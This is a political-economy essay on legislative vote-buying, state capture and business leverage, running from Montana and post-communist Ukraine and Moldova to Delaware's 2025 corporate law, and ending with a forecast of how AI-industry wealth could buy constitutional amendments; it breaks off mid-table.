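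Campaign money buys less certainty than a bribe to a legislator. Clark could pay for a particular vote and hear the member cast it, while Vare paid for publicity aimed at people who voted in secret. Nor could Vare pick out the few voters who held the balance and pay only them. Karol argues that direct election helped farmers' associations, labour unions and other groups with many members but little money, because they could now deliver votes that counted directly. Schiller and Stewart are right that money remained important in Senate elections, but the amendment gave groups with little money a better chance against those with more.

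For constitutional amendments, the closest equivalent is a compulsory referendum, the step that Zimbabwe's government left out in 2026.

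## Legislatures captured by oligarchs after communism

William Clark wanted only a US Senate seat from Montana's legislature, so he could stop paying legislators once he had it. After communism fell, some eastern European businessmen wanted favourable laws year after year, so they kept a group of legislators ready to vote their way.

### Paying for the law itself

This lasting arrangement is state capture, an idea the political scientist Joel Hellman and the economist Daniel Kaufmann developed in the late 1990s. In *State Capture in Transition*, they define it as giving officials illicit private gains to shape laws, policies and regulations. They contrast it with administrative corruption, in which the payer wants officials to bend an existing law. Whatever the size of the bribe, a company that pays a minister to overlook its unpaid taxes commits administrative corruption, while one that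 pays deputies to write an exemption into the tax code commits state capture.

Ordinary lobbyists try to shape the same laws without giving officials any private gain. Lobbying and capture are hard to distinguish, because people who control a parliament can also legalise their own methods, and Hellman and Kaufmann accept that capture can be legal. Buying votes once, as with the two votes in Colombia in 2004, can change a constitution without capturing the legislature if the sellers are free to vote as they like afterwards.

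Some recent definitions give politicians a larger role. Ismail (2025) finds that people now generally understand state capture as close collusion between the executive and a few wealthy businesspeople. In such a partnership, it can be hard to tell which side is the buyer.

### What managers reported in 1999

*Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture* (Hellman, Jones and colleagues, 2000) describes face-to-face interviews with managers at about 3,000 firms in 20 countries, held between June and August 1999. Later analyses added Albania and Latvia, bringing the total to nearly 4,000 firms. Quotas ensured that each national sample included small firms, large firms, exporters and state-owned companies.

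The managers reported whether private payments to officials had directly and significantly affected their business. One item covered the sale of parliamentary votes on laws. The table shows selected results from *Seize the state, seize the day* by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann.

| Country | Firms affected by the sale of parliamentary votes |
|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 5% |
| Slovenia | 8% |
| Belarus | 9% |
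| Hungary | 12% |
| Poland | 13% |
| Romania | 22% |
| Russia | 35% |
| Latvia | 40% |
| Azerbaijan | 41% |
| Moldova | 43% |
| Ukraine | 44% |

A low figure can mean a clean parliament, as it probably does in Slovenia. In Uzbekistan and Belarus it more likely means that parliament had too little power to be worth bribing, or that managers were afraid to answer.

The survey also identified "captor firms", whose managers said that they had made such payments. In high-capture countries, these firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were over five times as likely to say that their property rights had become more secure. Yet firms overall in those countries grew at less than half the rate of firms in low-capture countries. Hellman and Kaufmann conclude that capture enriches a few firms at everyone else's expense. They found that captors used their influence to block reforms that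 threatened their advantages.

### How far to trust the answers

Managers' answers about state capture are opinions, since few of them can have seen it happen. If a whole country is gloomy after a financial crisis or a scandal, its managers may overstate every problem, and its score will look worse than a more cheerful country's. The World Bank warned in a later review that optimism and economic conditions can change how large an obstacle corruption seems. It said comparisons over time can still be valid if the questions and sample design stay the same and analysts control for other influences. On that basis, it found little change in state capture between 2002 and 2005, but improvement in most kinds of administrative corruption.

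Hellman and colleagues checked whether national pessimism had skewed the answers to the 1999 survey. They compared managers' ratings of the telephone service with the number of lines per person, and their complaints about the exchange rate with how much it had moved. They found little sign that any country's managers systematically exaggerated or played down their problems. The test is less useful for judging whether managers knew how often deputies were bribed, because all managers use a telephone but few see a deputy take money.

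The samples were also small, and *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* reports 125 to 150 firms in most countries. A result of 40% from 150 firms has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the order of the top four countries means little, though the gap between them and Poland is real. The growth figures do not establish cause and effect, because firms that were already growing fast had more money for bribes, and high-capture countries differed from the others in many ways besides capture.

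### How Ukrainian businessmen kept deputies

Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, has 450 seats. An ordinary law needs 226 votes and a constitutional amendment needs 300. As in Zimbabwe, an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

In Ukraine in the early 2000s, President Leonid Kuchma's parliamentary majority consisted of factions tied to rival business groups. Rinat Akhmetov's group was based in the steel and coal region of Donetsk, Viktor Pinchuk's in Dnipropetrovsk, and Viktor Medvedchuk and Hryhoriy Surkis's in Kyiv. Other oligarchs backed the opposition.

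One way a businessman could get his own deputies into parliament was to place them on a party's list. In the 2006 and 2007 parliamentary elections, Ukrainians voted only for parties, and party leaders decided the order of the names on the lists. Someone who paid for a party's campaign could take a high place himself or fill several with employees and friends. Politicians and journalists put the price of a safe place at several million dollars, though they rarely had documents to prove it.

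The second method was to pay sitting deputies by the month. With a retainer, the buyer does not have to negotiate before each vote, and the deputy sells before he knows which of his votes will be pivotal. If a deputy gets $5,000 a month and votes 600 times a year, each vote costs the buyer $100, however important it is. Until parliament made it a crime in 2019, deputies also voted with absent colleagues' cards, so a faction could deliver those members' votes without their attendance.

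In 2012 Roman Zabzaliuk, a deputy from Yulia Tymoshenko's opposition bloc, said he had received $450,000 to leave it for a pro-government group. The group's leader, Ihor Rybakov, denied buying him and said the money was for medical treatment.

### Three ways to change Ukraine's constitution

In April 2004 Kuchma's side tried to move powers from the president to the prime minister and parliament before his opponent Viktor Yushchenko could win the presidency. The president's factions, together with the Communists and the Socialists, nominally had more than 300 members, but the amendment got 294 votes. Some members of the president's factions withheld theirs.

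That December, after a rigged election had brought huge crowds onto the streets, much the same amendment passed with 402 votes. Parliament voted on it in one package with the election law changes that Yushchenko's side needed for a fair rerun. This logroll gave each camp something it could not have bought from the other.

Viktor Yanukovych, whose Party of Regions had Akhmetov's backing, won the presidency in February 2010 and needed a parliamentary majority to form a friendly government. His party and its two allies had 219 deputies, seven too few. Under the 2004 constitutional amendment, only factions could form a coalition, and a deputy who left his faction lost his seat. In March, parliament changed its rules by an ordinary vote to let individual deputies join a coalition. Sixteen opposition deputies then joined without formally leaving their factions. Ukrainians called such defectors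 *tushky*, or carcasses. Opponents said the defectors had been paid, but no court has established what most of the 16 received.

Yanukovych also wanted back the powers that the 2004 amendment had taken from the presidency. That summer 252 deputies, 48 fewer than an amendment needed, asked the Constitutional Court to annul the 2004 amendment because of errors in how parliament had passed it. Four of the court's 18 judges left, and parliament and other bodies loyal to the president appointed their replacements. On 30 September the court restored the old constitution, and Yanukovych got the powers back without a two-thirds vote.

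His majority went on growing. In February 2011 parliament passed an amendment with 310 votes that extended its own term from the four years in the restored text to five. This kept deputies elected in 2007 in their seats for about a year and a half longer, which gave even those who had not been paid for their votes a reason to support it.

### The bribery cases of 2025 and 2026

On 27 December 2025, Ukraine's specialised anti-corruption bureau (NABU) and anti-corruption prosecutor's office (SAPO) notified five deputies from Servant of the People, President Volodymyr Zelensky's party, that they were suspects in a vote-selling scheme. According to Transparency International Ukraine's *Paid “Needed” Votes*, the organisers decided which bills to support or block and sent instructions through a WhatsApp group. Each deputy received between $2,000 and $20,000, depending on attendance and how many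 of the chosen decisions they had supported. NABU's *Bribery in Verkhovna Rada* describes cash handed over after the votes.

Paying legislators to attend makes sense where an absence counts as a no vote. The attendance payments also suggest that some of the money went to keeping nominal supporters present, as it probably had in Scotland in 1706.

One deputy allegedly received at least $145,000 in November and December to share out, according to Babel's *Five MPs were suspected of taking bribes for voting*. At the stated rates, that would cover anywhere from seven to 72 payments, so the sum does not show how many votes the group controlled. Babel reported that the court set bail at between 16.6 million and 40 million hryvnias for each of the five and ordered them to surrender their passports. They are charged with taking bribes as an organised group. *Five Servant of People MPs served suspicion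 notices over bribes*, published by Censor.NET, reports that all five had voted in July 2025 to dismantle the two agencies now pursuing them. Parliament reversed that law within days, after protests.

The second case concerns Tymoshenko, a former prime minister who leads the Batkivshchyna party. Investigators say that after they exposed the first group in December, she began negotiating with deputies to pay them regularly and in advance. NABU's *Head of a parliamentary faction notified of suspicion* alleges that the deputies would sometimes have had to abstain or not take part in the vote. That would have let her block bills without asking members of other parties to vote openly against their own side.

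In recordings released by NABU, the former Ukrainian prime minister reportedly offers three people $10,000 a month each (JURIST, *Former Ukraine prime minister charged with bribery*). She rejects the accusations as absurd and suggests that somebody is clearing away competitors before an election. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found the accusation plausible because paying deputies was "essentially the norm" at the height of her career.

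On 12 May 2026 an appeals panel refused to cancel the notice of suspicion against Yulia Tymoshenko. It relied partly on seized cash that matched the sums witnesses had named, according to The Public's *The High Anti-Corruption Court has upheld the charges against Yulia Tymoshenko*. The case has since reached the High Anti-Corruption Court. At the first preparatory hearing, her lawyers said they had asked for the case to be transferred to another court, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Tymoshenko Bribery Offer Case*. Pervak's *ВАКС значно зменшив заставу для Тимошенко* reported that her bail fell in October from 33 million hryvnias (about $760,000) to 266,000 (about $6,000). On 1 December, Regionews.UA's *Винагороди за голосування у Раді* still described the trial as upcoming.

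People outside Yulia Tymoshenko's party have also criticised her prosecution. Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *The Yulia Tymoshenko Case* contains a brief in which two former judges of the European Court of Human Rights raise possible entrapment, limits on the defence's access to evidence and signs of a political purpose.

### Moldova's last buyer

Moldova scored almost as badly as Ukraine in 1999. RFE/RL reported that over 40% of Moldovan firms thought private interests controlled parliament, and about a third thought court and presidential decisions were for sale. By the early 2010s several wealthy politicians shared power in coalition governments. The most important were Vlad Filat, a former prime minister, and Vlad Plahotniuc, who owned television channels and financed the Democratic Party.

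The Democrats won only 19 of the 101 seats in the November 2014 election, four fewer than Filat's party. Around the same time, about $1 billion disappeared from three Moldovan banks. In October 2015 parliament lifted Filat's immunity, and officers led him out of the building. A court later sentenced him to nine years in prison for corruption linked to the banks. Plahotniuc's critics said he controlled the prosecutors.

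Deputies then shifted their support to Plahotniuc. Fourteen of the 21 Communists left their party in December 2015, and in January 2016 a government of his allies took office with 57 votes. By 2017 the Democrats had 42 seats, more than double the number they had won at the election. Opponents alleged bribery and blackmail with criminal files, and Plahotniuc denied wrongdoing. After Filat's arrest, deputies with something to hide had reason to fear prosecution even without an explicit threat.

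### One buyer against several

A rival who can match each offer should raise the price of every vote. The table compares what the two parliaments did when several businessmen competed and when one man dominated.

| Vote | Who held the votes | For | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, April 2004: weaker presidency | Rival business factions | 294 | 300 |
| Ukraine, December 2004: the same in a package | Both camps, by agreement | 402 | 300 |
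| Ukraine, February 2011: five-year parliament | One dominant party | 310 | 300 |
| Moldova, July 2017: new election system | Plahotniuc and the Socialists | 74 | 51 |
| Moldova, October 2018: EU membership as a constitutional goal | Plahotniuc without the Socialists | 61 | 67 |

Ukraine supports the idea that competing owners block one another, since the chamber and the threshold were the same in 2004 and 2011. But the comparison is loose, because deputies in 2011 were also voting to lengthen their own term, and Yanukovych had the state's powers of appointment and prosecution as well as his backers' money.

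In Moldova, Plahotniuc became far more powerful than his rivals but never controlled two-thirds of parliament. The 74 votes he won for a new electoral system in 2017 included those of the Socialists, who expected to gain seats from it. Without the Socialists, he fell six votes short of the two-thirds needed to add a European integration clause to the constitution.

The evidence on prices is thinner. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine charges ex-PM Tymoshenko with bribing MPs, sets $761,000 bail* contrasts Tymoshenko's alleged rate of $10,000 a month with earlier rates of $2,000 to $5,000. Investigators say that she was filling a gap left by the first group, so the increase may not reflect two buyers bidding against each other. Deputies may instead have wanted more money because five colleagues had just become suspects.

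All of these buyers could probably have afforded a supermajority. At $10,000 a month each, 300 Ukrainian deputies would cost $36 million a year, and Akhmetov was worth billions. At the same rate, 67 Moldovan deputies would cost about $8 million a year. Rivals were an obstacle because they had their own television channels and deputies, and a reason to fear whoever won.

Hellman and Kaufmann found that competition for political influence reduces capture, yet Ukraine and Moldova had many competing tycoons and the highest capture scores in the survey. The competition they describe also involves voters, small firms and governments that lose office. When a few tycoons bid against each other, their rivalry can keep any one of them from rewriting the constitution, but all of them can still buy ordinary laws. The survey cannot show whether this explanation is right because it did not record how many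 buyers there were.

Dominance did not last in Ukraine or Moldova. On 21 February 2014, the day after police gunfire killed dozens of protesters in Kyiv, 386 deputies voted to bring back the 2004 constitution, and a day later 328 voted to remove Yanukovych. In Moldova, Plahotniuc's Democrats won only 30 seats in 2019. That June the Socialists and a pro-European alliance, who agreed on little else, elected a government with 61 votes, and Plahotniuc left the country within a week. Prosecutors later charged the Socialist president, Igor Dodon, with taking a bag of money from Plahotniuc just before the deal. Dodon denies the charge.

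## Leverage without payment: firms a state cannot afford to lose

Plahotniuc and Ukraine's tycoons had to keep deputies loyal with money or fear of prosecution. A company that supplies a large share of a state's jobs or revenue may get the law it wants without paying anybody, because legislators worry about what would happen if it closed or left.

### Why officials look after business

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of this influence in *Politics and Markets* (1977). According to Anderson's *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom* (2014), the book compares how capitalist and socialist systems use markets and authority to coordinate people. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books explained that Lindblom thought people contrasted free markets and coercive governments too sharply, since each depends on the other.

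In a market economy, businesspeople decide where to build, what to make and how many workers to hire. A government can forbid a firm to do something, but it usually cannot order the firm to invest. If firms invest less, people lose their jobs, tax revenue falls and voters blame whoever is in office. Officials therefore try to keep businesses content even when businesses have not asked for anything. In a 1982 essay, Lindblom compared the market to a prison because it punishes reforms automatically. Firms cut back when a reform makes their work less profitable, even if none of them intends to punish the government.

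Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein modeled this theory formally in a 1988 article that later became the book chapter *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski 2010). They found that with the right taxes and transfers, a government can divide income between workers and owners almost however it likes without reducing investment. But owners do invest less when they expect such a policy to take effect in the future.

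Suppose an owner can spend a profit of 100 today or invest it and have 120 next year. A tax takes half of any profit she spends and nothing from what she reinvests. She can have 50 today or 60 next year, so investing still earns her 20%. If the tax starts only next year, she can have 100 today or 60 next year, so she will spend the money now.

This matters for constitutional amendments because they take a long time to pass. A long notice period like Zimbabwe's helps the opponents of a bought amendment, but it would also give investors time to react against one that was not bought.

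Structural power is influence that comes from the harm a firm's ordinary decisions could do. Suppose a state is considering a tax on mines. If the finance minister drops it because mining investment fell in a neighbouring state, the mine owners have used structural power without saying anything. If an owner announces that she will close her mine unless the minister drops the tax, she is making an explicit threat. If she hires a former legislator to argue that the tax would raise little money, she is lobbying. A firm can use all three at once, and none of them is a bribe, because no legislator receives anything.

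### One threat for the whole chamber

In the 100-seat chamber with 45 supporters, a lone buyer had to spend 253 to win a two-thirds majority. Suppose a firm says it will close its plants unless the amendment passes, and each member values keeping them open at 22. The 22 mildest opponents, whose prices run from 1 to 22, would all vote yes rather than see the amendment fail, so the firm gets its 67 votes without paying anyone.

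A higher threshold also protects less against threats than against bribes. Raising it from 51 votes to 67 multiplies the bribes needed by twelve, but the harm that members must fear less than quadruples, from 6 to 22.

The threat is weaker than a bribe in one respect, because if the amendment passes, the plants stay open for everyone, including people who voted no. A member who expects 67 others to vote yes can therefore vote her conscience without losing the jobs. She has to vote yes only if her vote is pivotal or if voters will blame her for holding out. Dal Bó's offer, by contrast, is cheapest when no vote is pivotal.

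Someone buying votes has to win each chamber separately, whereas a firm's threat to shut down puts pressure on both at once. The threat puts less pressure on legislators in other states. Closing the mines in Montana would have frightened few legislators in Georgia, so it would have done little to get a US amendment ratified.

### Montana, 1903

Standard Oil executives formed the Amalgamated Copper Company, which dominated Montana's copper industry in the early 1900s. Its rival Augustus Heinze had spent heavily to elect two judges in Butte, and they sided with him in every case Amalgamated brought, according to a textbook from the Montana Historical Society. Mining law let the owner of a claim follow a vein from the surface into neighbouring claims. Heinze used a tiny claim to tunnel into Amalgamated's mines, and took millions of dollars' worth of copper while the company's appeals dragged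 on.

In October 1903 one of the judges, William Clancy, awarded Heinze a valuable mine and in effect declared Amalgamated an illegal trust (Jacobsen 1987, *The Battle for Direct Legislation*). Amalgamated could probably have overturned the rulings on appeal, but Heinze would have kept taking ore in the meantime. Instead it closed everything it owned in Montana except its newspapers, putting about 15,000 people out of work. It then offered in one of those newspapers to reopen if Governor Joseph Toole called a special session of the legislature to move its cases out of Butte.

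Thousands of people petitioned Toole for the session, and the Butte miners' union supported it. On 10 November he called legislators to meet on 1 December. *Rejoicings in Butte and Work Resumed*, a newspaper report of the time, said the company's works would reopen at once. The state textbook says work resumed only after the law had passed, but *Montana Legislature in Session*, a second report from 1903, also says the company reopened on the promise of a session.

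The legislature passed the law that Amalgamated wanted. Either side in a case could now remove a judge by swearing that it had reason to think him biased, according to the Weekly Missoulian's account of the bill.

The shutdown may have changed few legislators' votes, since they had already passed similar bills twice. Toole vetoed the 1901 bill, and the state's Supreme Court struck down the early 1903 law on technical grounds. The company mainly gained the governor's cooperation and a law within weeks.

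Montana's voters then also put pressure on legislators without paying them, by threatening their seats. Like the fear of losing the mines, this threat affected the whole chamber at once. Early in 1903, an amendment to let voters propose laws and reject those the legislature passed fell three votes short of two-thirds in the state senate. Seven of the 11 senators who voted against it were up for re-election in 1904, and only one returned. In 1905 both houses unanimously passed a version of the amendment, and voters approved it the next year. Jacobsen attributes the change to anger at the shutdown, but finds that the reform did not end the copper industry's underlying power.

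### Delaware, 2025

Many US companies have their legal home in Delaware, whatever state they work in, and Delaware law governs disputes between their managers and shareholders. A company can move its legal home without moving any employees. According to the Delaware Code, the state's constitution requires the votes of two-thirds of all members of each house to pass a general incorporation law. Changes to the existing corporation law need the same majority.

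In 2024 the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which decides corporate cases, ruled for a small shareholder who had challenged Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Musk moved the legal homes of Tesla and SpaceX to other states. Early in 2025 Meta, Dropbox and the investment firm Pershing Square openly discussed leaving too. Governor Matt Meyer and state lawmakers soon began work on Senate Bill 21, according to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer signs corporate law overhaul legislation*.

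The bill made it easier for founders and powerful executives to do deals with their own companies. Under it, someone with less than half of the shares counts as a controlling shareholder only if they hold at least a third and have a managerial role. The bill also limits the internal documents that shareholders can demand. The votes are in LegiScan's *DE SB21* (2025).

| Chamber | Members | Needed | For | Against | Absent |
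|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 13 March | 21 | 14 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| House, 25 March | 41 | 28 | 32 | 7 | 2 |

Opponents could have stopped the bill in the House only by getting five of its 32 supporters to vote against it or stay away. They offered five amendments, and none got more than nine votes. Meyer signed the bill the same evening.

Delaware's legislature is also the only one that can amend its state's constitution without a popular vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Delaware Constitution*. Like Senate Bill 21, an amendment needs two-thirds of all members of each house, but in two successive legislatures. The bill's majorities would have been large enough for the first of those votes.

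Taxes on corporations, partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) brought in $1.83 billion of Delaware's $6.69 billion of general revenue in the 2025 financial year, or 27%, according to the state's forecasting council, DEFAC (2026). Including business filing fees raises the share to about 30%. WHYY reported a higher figure of about $2.2 billion, over a third of the budget.

No single company accounts for much of this. Delaware capped the franchise tax, its annual charge on corporations, at $250,000 for the largest companies. If all five companies named above had paid the maximum, losing them would have cost the state $1.25 million a year, or about 0.02% of general revenue. About 270 such companies would have had to leave before the state lost 1% of that revenue. The threat was serious only if many others would follow, and legislators had to guess whether they would.

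Supporters argued that the bill was good policy in its own right. They said recent rulings had given small investors too much power, and Meyer promised "clarity and predictability", as the Cape Gazette reported in *Chancery Court bill becomes law* (2025). In *Governor Meyer Calls for Swift Passage of Senate Bill 21* (2025), his office pointed to the corporate leaders and legal experts who had helped develop the bill. A state that depends on revenue from corporate law has good reason to consult the companies that use it. Opponents called it the "billionaires' bill" and said it let executives profit at other shareholders' expense.

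Fear that companies would leave also shaped debate over the bill's details. Representative Sophie Phillips proposed letting each company choose whether to adopt the new rules. The bill's House sponsor, Krista Griffith, replied that this would burden companies and encourage more of them to leave.

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the law in court, and on 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*, the court found that the law neither unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery nor unconstitutionally wiped out claims that had arisen before it passed. Neither issue concerned the pressure on legislators. Even Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the act for the state, says that it passed amid concern about companies relocating.

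### How many would have left

A firm has good reason to exaggerate its threat to leave, because it loses nothing by bluffing if legislators give way. In 2018 the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies of tax breaks and subsidies and estimated that these incentives had changed the location decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that received them.

Legislators who know this should discount a firm's threats. If members of the 100-seat chamber think a threat has a one in four chance of being real, the firm must threaten harm worth 88, not 22, to be sure of 67 votes. Amalgamated did not face this discount because it had already closed.

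Delaware's later figures do not show whether the bill kept companies in the state or whether most of them were never going to leave. DEFAC expected franchise tax revenue to rise 1% in the 2026 financial year and then stay flat until 2028. State Senator Trey Paradee, who chairs the committee that writes the budget, called the 1% "a low number", Delaware Public Media reported in *May DEFAC* (2026). Minutes of a DEFAC meeting in May 2026 record 15.4% more new business entities than in 2024.

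Legislators had also voted on Senate Bill 21 without a recent presentation of the state's franchise figures. The one given that month was the first in two years, according to WHYY's *Delaware officials present updated corporate franchise numbers*.

Delaware's lawmakers were not afraid of every business. In May 2026 the state raised the annual tax on partnerships and LLCs from $300 to $400, according to the Caesar Rodney Institute, a think tank. Few owners would move to save $100 a year.

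### Fights that firms lose

Business often loses despite its structural power. *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), by the political scientist David Vogel, describes how US companies suffered one defeat after another around 1970, when Congress passed strict laws on pollution and workplace safety.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, Pepper Culpepper argues that politicians defer to managers when few voters are paying attention, because managers know the subject and care about it most. Once voters take an interest, politicians can gain by opposing the managers.

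Delaware fits this only partly. The Senate passed the bill without debate or opposition. By the time it reached the House, it had attracted campaign mailings and hostile articles, but only seven members voted no, half of the 14 needed to block it. In Montana the whole state was watching, which helped Amalgamated at first because people without wages wanted the special session, but hurt the company's political allies a year later. Publicity probably weakens quiet influence more than it weakens a threat that is already hurting people.

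In March 2024 the Minneapolis city council set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers, and both companies said they would stop operating in the city. The mayor vetoed the ordinance. An override required nine of the council's 13 votes, so the companies needed only five members to uphold the veto. The council overrode it 10 to 3. That May, Minnesota's legislature replaced the ordinance with a state law setting lower rates, and both companies stayed.

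Canada's parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023, although Meta and Google had warned that they would remove news from their services if they had to pay publishers for it. Meta removed news that August, while Google kept showing it after agreeing to pay C$100 million a year. Losing news on Facebook hurt publishers, but it put far fewer jobs at risk than closing Montana's mines, so legislators could more easily refuse the companies' demands.

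### Pressure or representation

Legislators are supposed to care about their constituents' jobs and public services. If a tax would make a mine unprofitable, a member who votes against it to keep the mine open is doing her job. On this view, structural power is only another name for a policy's consequences, and a two-thirds majority that takes those consequences into account is genuine.

The argument is sound when the harm follows from the policy itself. Amalgamated had a real grievance, since Heinze was taking its ore with the help of friendly judges. But the rulings had not made it impossible to operate, because the company reopened as soon as Toole called the session, before any law had changed. It was using the closure to force the legislature to act. Delaware's companies were more like ordinary customers, because they disliked the state's corporate law and could get a different one elsewhere.

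Constitutional amendments often make this distinction clearer. A company has an obvious business interest in corporate law, but a mining company has little reason to care whether a president serves five years or seven. If it threatened to close its mines unless the legislature chose seven, any harm would come from the company's decision, not from the five-year term. Legislators who gave in might still be protecting their constituents, but the two-thirds majority would show the company's power rather than support for a longer term.

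## What a buyer enriched by AI could offer

Amalgamated Copper could cut off wages across one state, and William Clark could outbid another rich man for a few dozen legislators. A company or founder made rich by artificial intelligence (AI) might one day be able to do both in a large country. This is a forecast, and by December 2026 no evidence had emerged that anyone had bought a constitutional amendment with money from AI. But AI companies and their investors had spent heavily on elections, and some governments had come to rely on the industry for revenue.

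### A fortune that outgrows the threshold

A buyer who faces a rival must spend a multiple of W, the most the rival would pay to keep the constitution as it is. In a chamber of 100 members who are indifferent to the amendment, the multiple is 2.0 for 51 votes, 2.9 for 67 and 3.8 for 75. If the amendment's opponents can raise $100 million between them, 67 votes would cost the buyer about $290 million and 75 votes about $380 million. If the opponent is another giant company willing to spend $100 billion, the totals rise to about $290 billion and $380 billion.

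| | 51 votes | 67 votes | 75 votes | 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill if opponents have $100 million | $200 million | $294 million | $385 million | $10 billion |
| That bill as a share of a $10 billion fortune | 2% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 100% |
| That bill as a share of a $1 trillion fortune | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 1% |
| Bill if a rival giant has $100 billion | $200 billion | $294 billion | $385 billion | $10 trillion |

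Raising the threshold from 51 votes to 75 roughly doubles the buyer's cost, while a hundredfold growth in the buyer's fortune makes any cost a hundred times easier to pay. No threshold could make up for that growth, because even unanimity costs only 50 times as much as a bare majority. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that he could imagine personal fortunes well into the trillions of dollars.

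### Who would bid against a giant

In the chamber of 100, a rival can deter the buyer if it is willing to spend more than 50% of the amendment's value to the buyer under a bare majority, 34% under a two-thirds rule or 26% under a three-quarters rule. For a US amendment, about 5% is enough, because the buyer would have to pay roughly 21 times W, the most the rival would spend.

Suppose an amendment would give one AI company the only licence to run the most powerful systems. The company would gain $60 billion and a competitor would lose $25 billion. Buying enough votes would cost $50 billion under a bare-majority rule, so the company would go ahead, but $73.5 billion under a two-thirds rule, so it would not. If the only opponents were unions and citizens' groups with $100 million, the company would pay less than $300 million under either rule for the same $60 billion gain. A high threshold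 is therefore most useful when the buyer has a rival of similar size, and least useful when a very large buyer has no such rival.

Having several large AI companies does not guarantee a high W, because they may want the same thing. Every AI company might gain from a constitutional limit on taxing computing power, in which case none would pay to stop it. Even if ten companies would each lose $5 billion from an amendment, each might wait for the others to pay to stop it. And if AI companies have no stake in an amendment, W is again only what the opposition and the public can raise.

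### Better estimates and bigger promises

In the earlier chamber with 45 supporters and 55 opponents, a lone buyer who knew every member's price paid 253 for a two-thirds majority, while one who didn't know the prices and had to offer everybody the same amount paid 1,474. Software that reads members' speeches, debts and donor lists might estimate the prices. Suppose its estimates are never wrong by more than 3 and the errors average out to zero. The buyer adds 3 to each estimate to make sure her offers are high enough, then pays the 22 opponents who look cheapest. Her total payment averages at most 319, close to the 306 that the uninformed buyer paid for a bare majority. The gain would go mainly to outsiders such as companies, which lack a party whip's knowledge of members. There is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to price legislators.

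A larger fortune would also make a conditional promise easier to believe. Dal Bó's buyer pays very little only if members think she could compensate them in full. If each member of Congress would want $10 million, she would need about $3.6 billion for 290 representatives and 67 senators. Almost no one could pay that today, but it would be about 0.4% of a trillion-dollar fortune.

A buyer's promise to pay becomes less believable as her amendment becomes more ambitious. British ministers tried to settle their Irish debts after 1800 because they feared exposure. A buyer whose amendment gave her control of the courts and prosecutors would have less to fear. Sensible members would therefore want their money first, and she could no longer buy their votes cheaply.

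### AI money in the 2026 US elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The industry could afford far more. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that US spending on data centres and the computers inside them is about $840 billion a year, or $79 million every 50 minutes. If opponents of a US constitutional amendment also had $79 million (W), buying the amendment would cost roughly 21 W, or $1.7 billion, which is about 17 hours of that spending.

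Most of the money came from two networks that want different laws. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, and that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

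Outsiders cannot see all of the money. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A tracker run by the technology newsletter Citation Needed shows $80.8 million in Leading the Future's super PACs. Part of the difference may be money held by an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

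The two networks spent the most in a June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated its target with about half as much money as its rival, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation.

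In the general election, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. According to Sledge, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races by late October. The candidate they spent most on in a competitive race was Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the AI money behind her at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

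Other technology money also did badly. White counted 12 competitive races, called by the next morning, in which crypto or AI groups had taken a side, and their side lost nine. The groups spent $74.7 million in the races they lost and $28.3 million in those they won, though most of the losing money was the $64 million that crypto groups spent against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company but made most of his fortune from cars and rockets, spent more than $200 million trying to elect Ken Paxton to the Senate from Texas, and Paxton lost by ten points. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, quotes a forecaster who puts Musk's spending at about $450 million.

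These defeats show that money is a poor way to choose legislators when voters are paying attention. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could buy legislators already in office, who can sell a vote directly. The groups' influence over sitting members comes partly from fear. Fairshake, the main crypto network, took credit for Brown's defeat in 2024, but Brown won in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that lawmakers now have less reason to be afraid. But all 74 favourites Fairshake backed won, and some of them may feel grateful to it.

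### Governments that rely on AI revenue

South Korea depends heavily on two companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, whose memory chips go into AI data centres. The finance ministry expects their combined operating profit to reach 638 trillion won in 2026, up from 91 trillion the year before, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). That is more than the state expects to collect in all taxes. The table compares South Korea with the United States and California.

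| Place | What relies on AI | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
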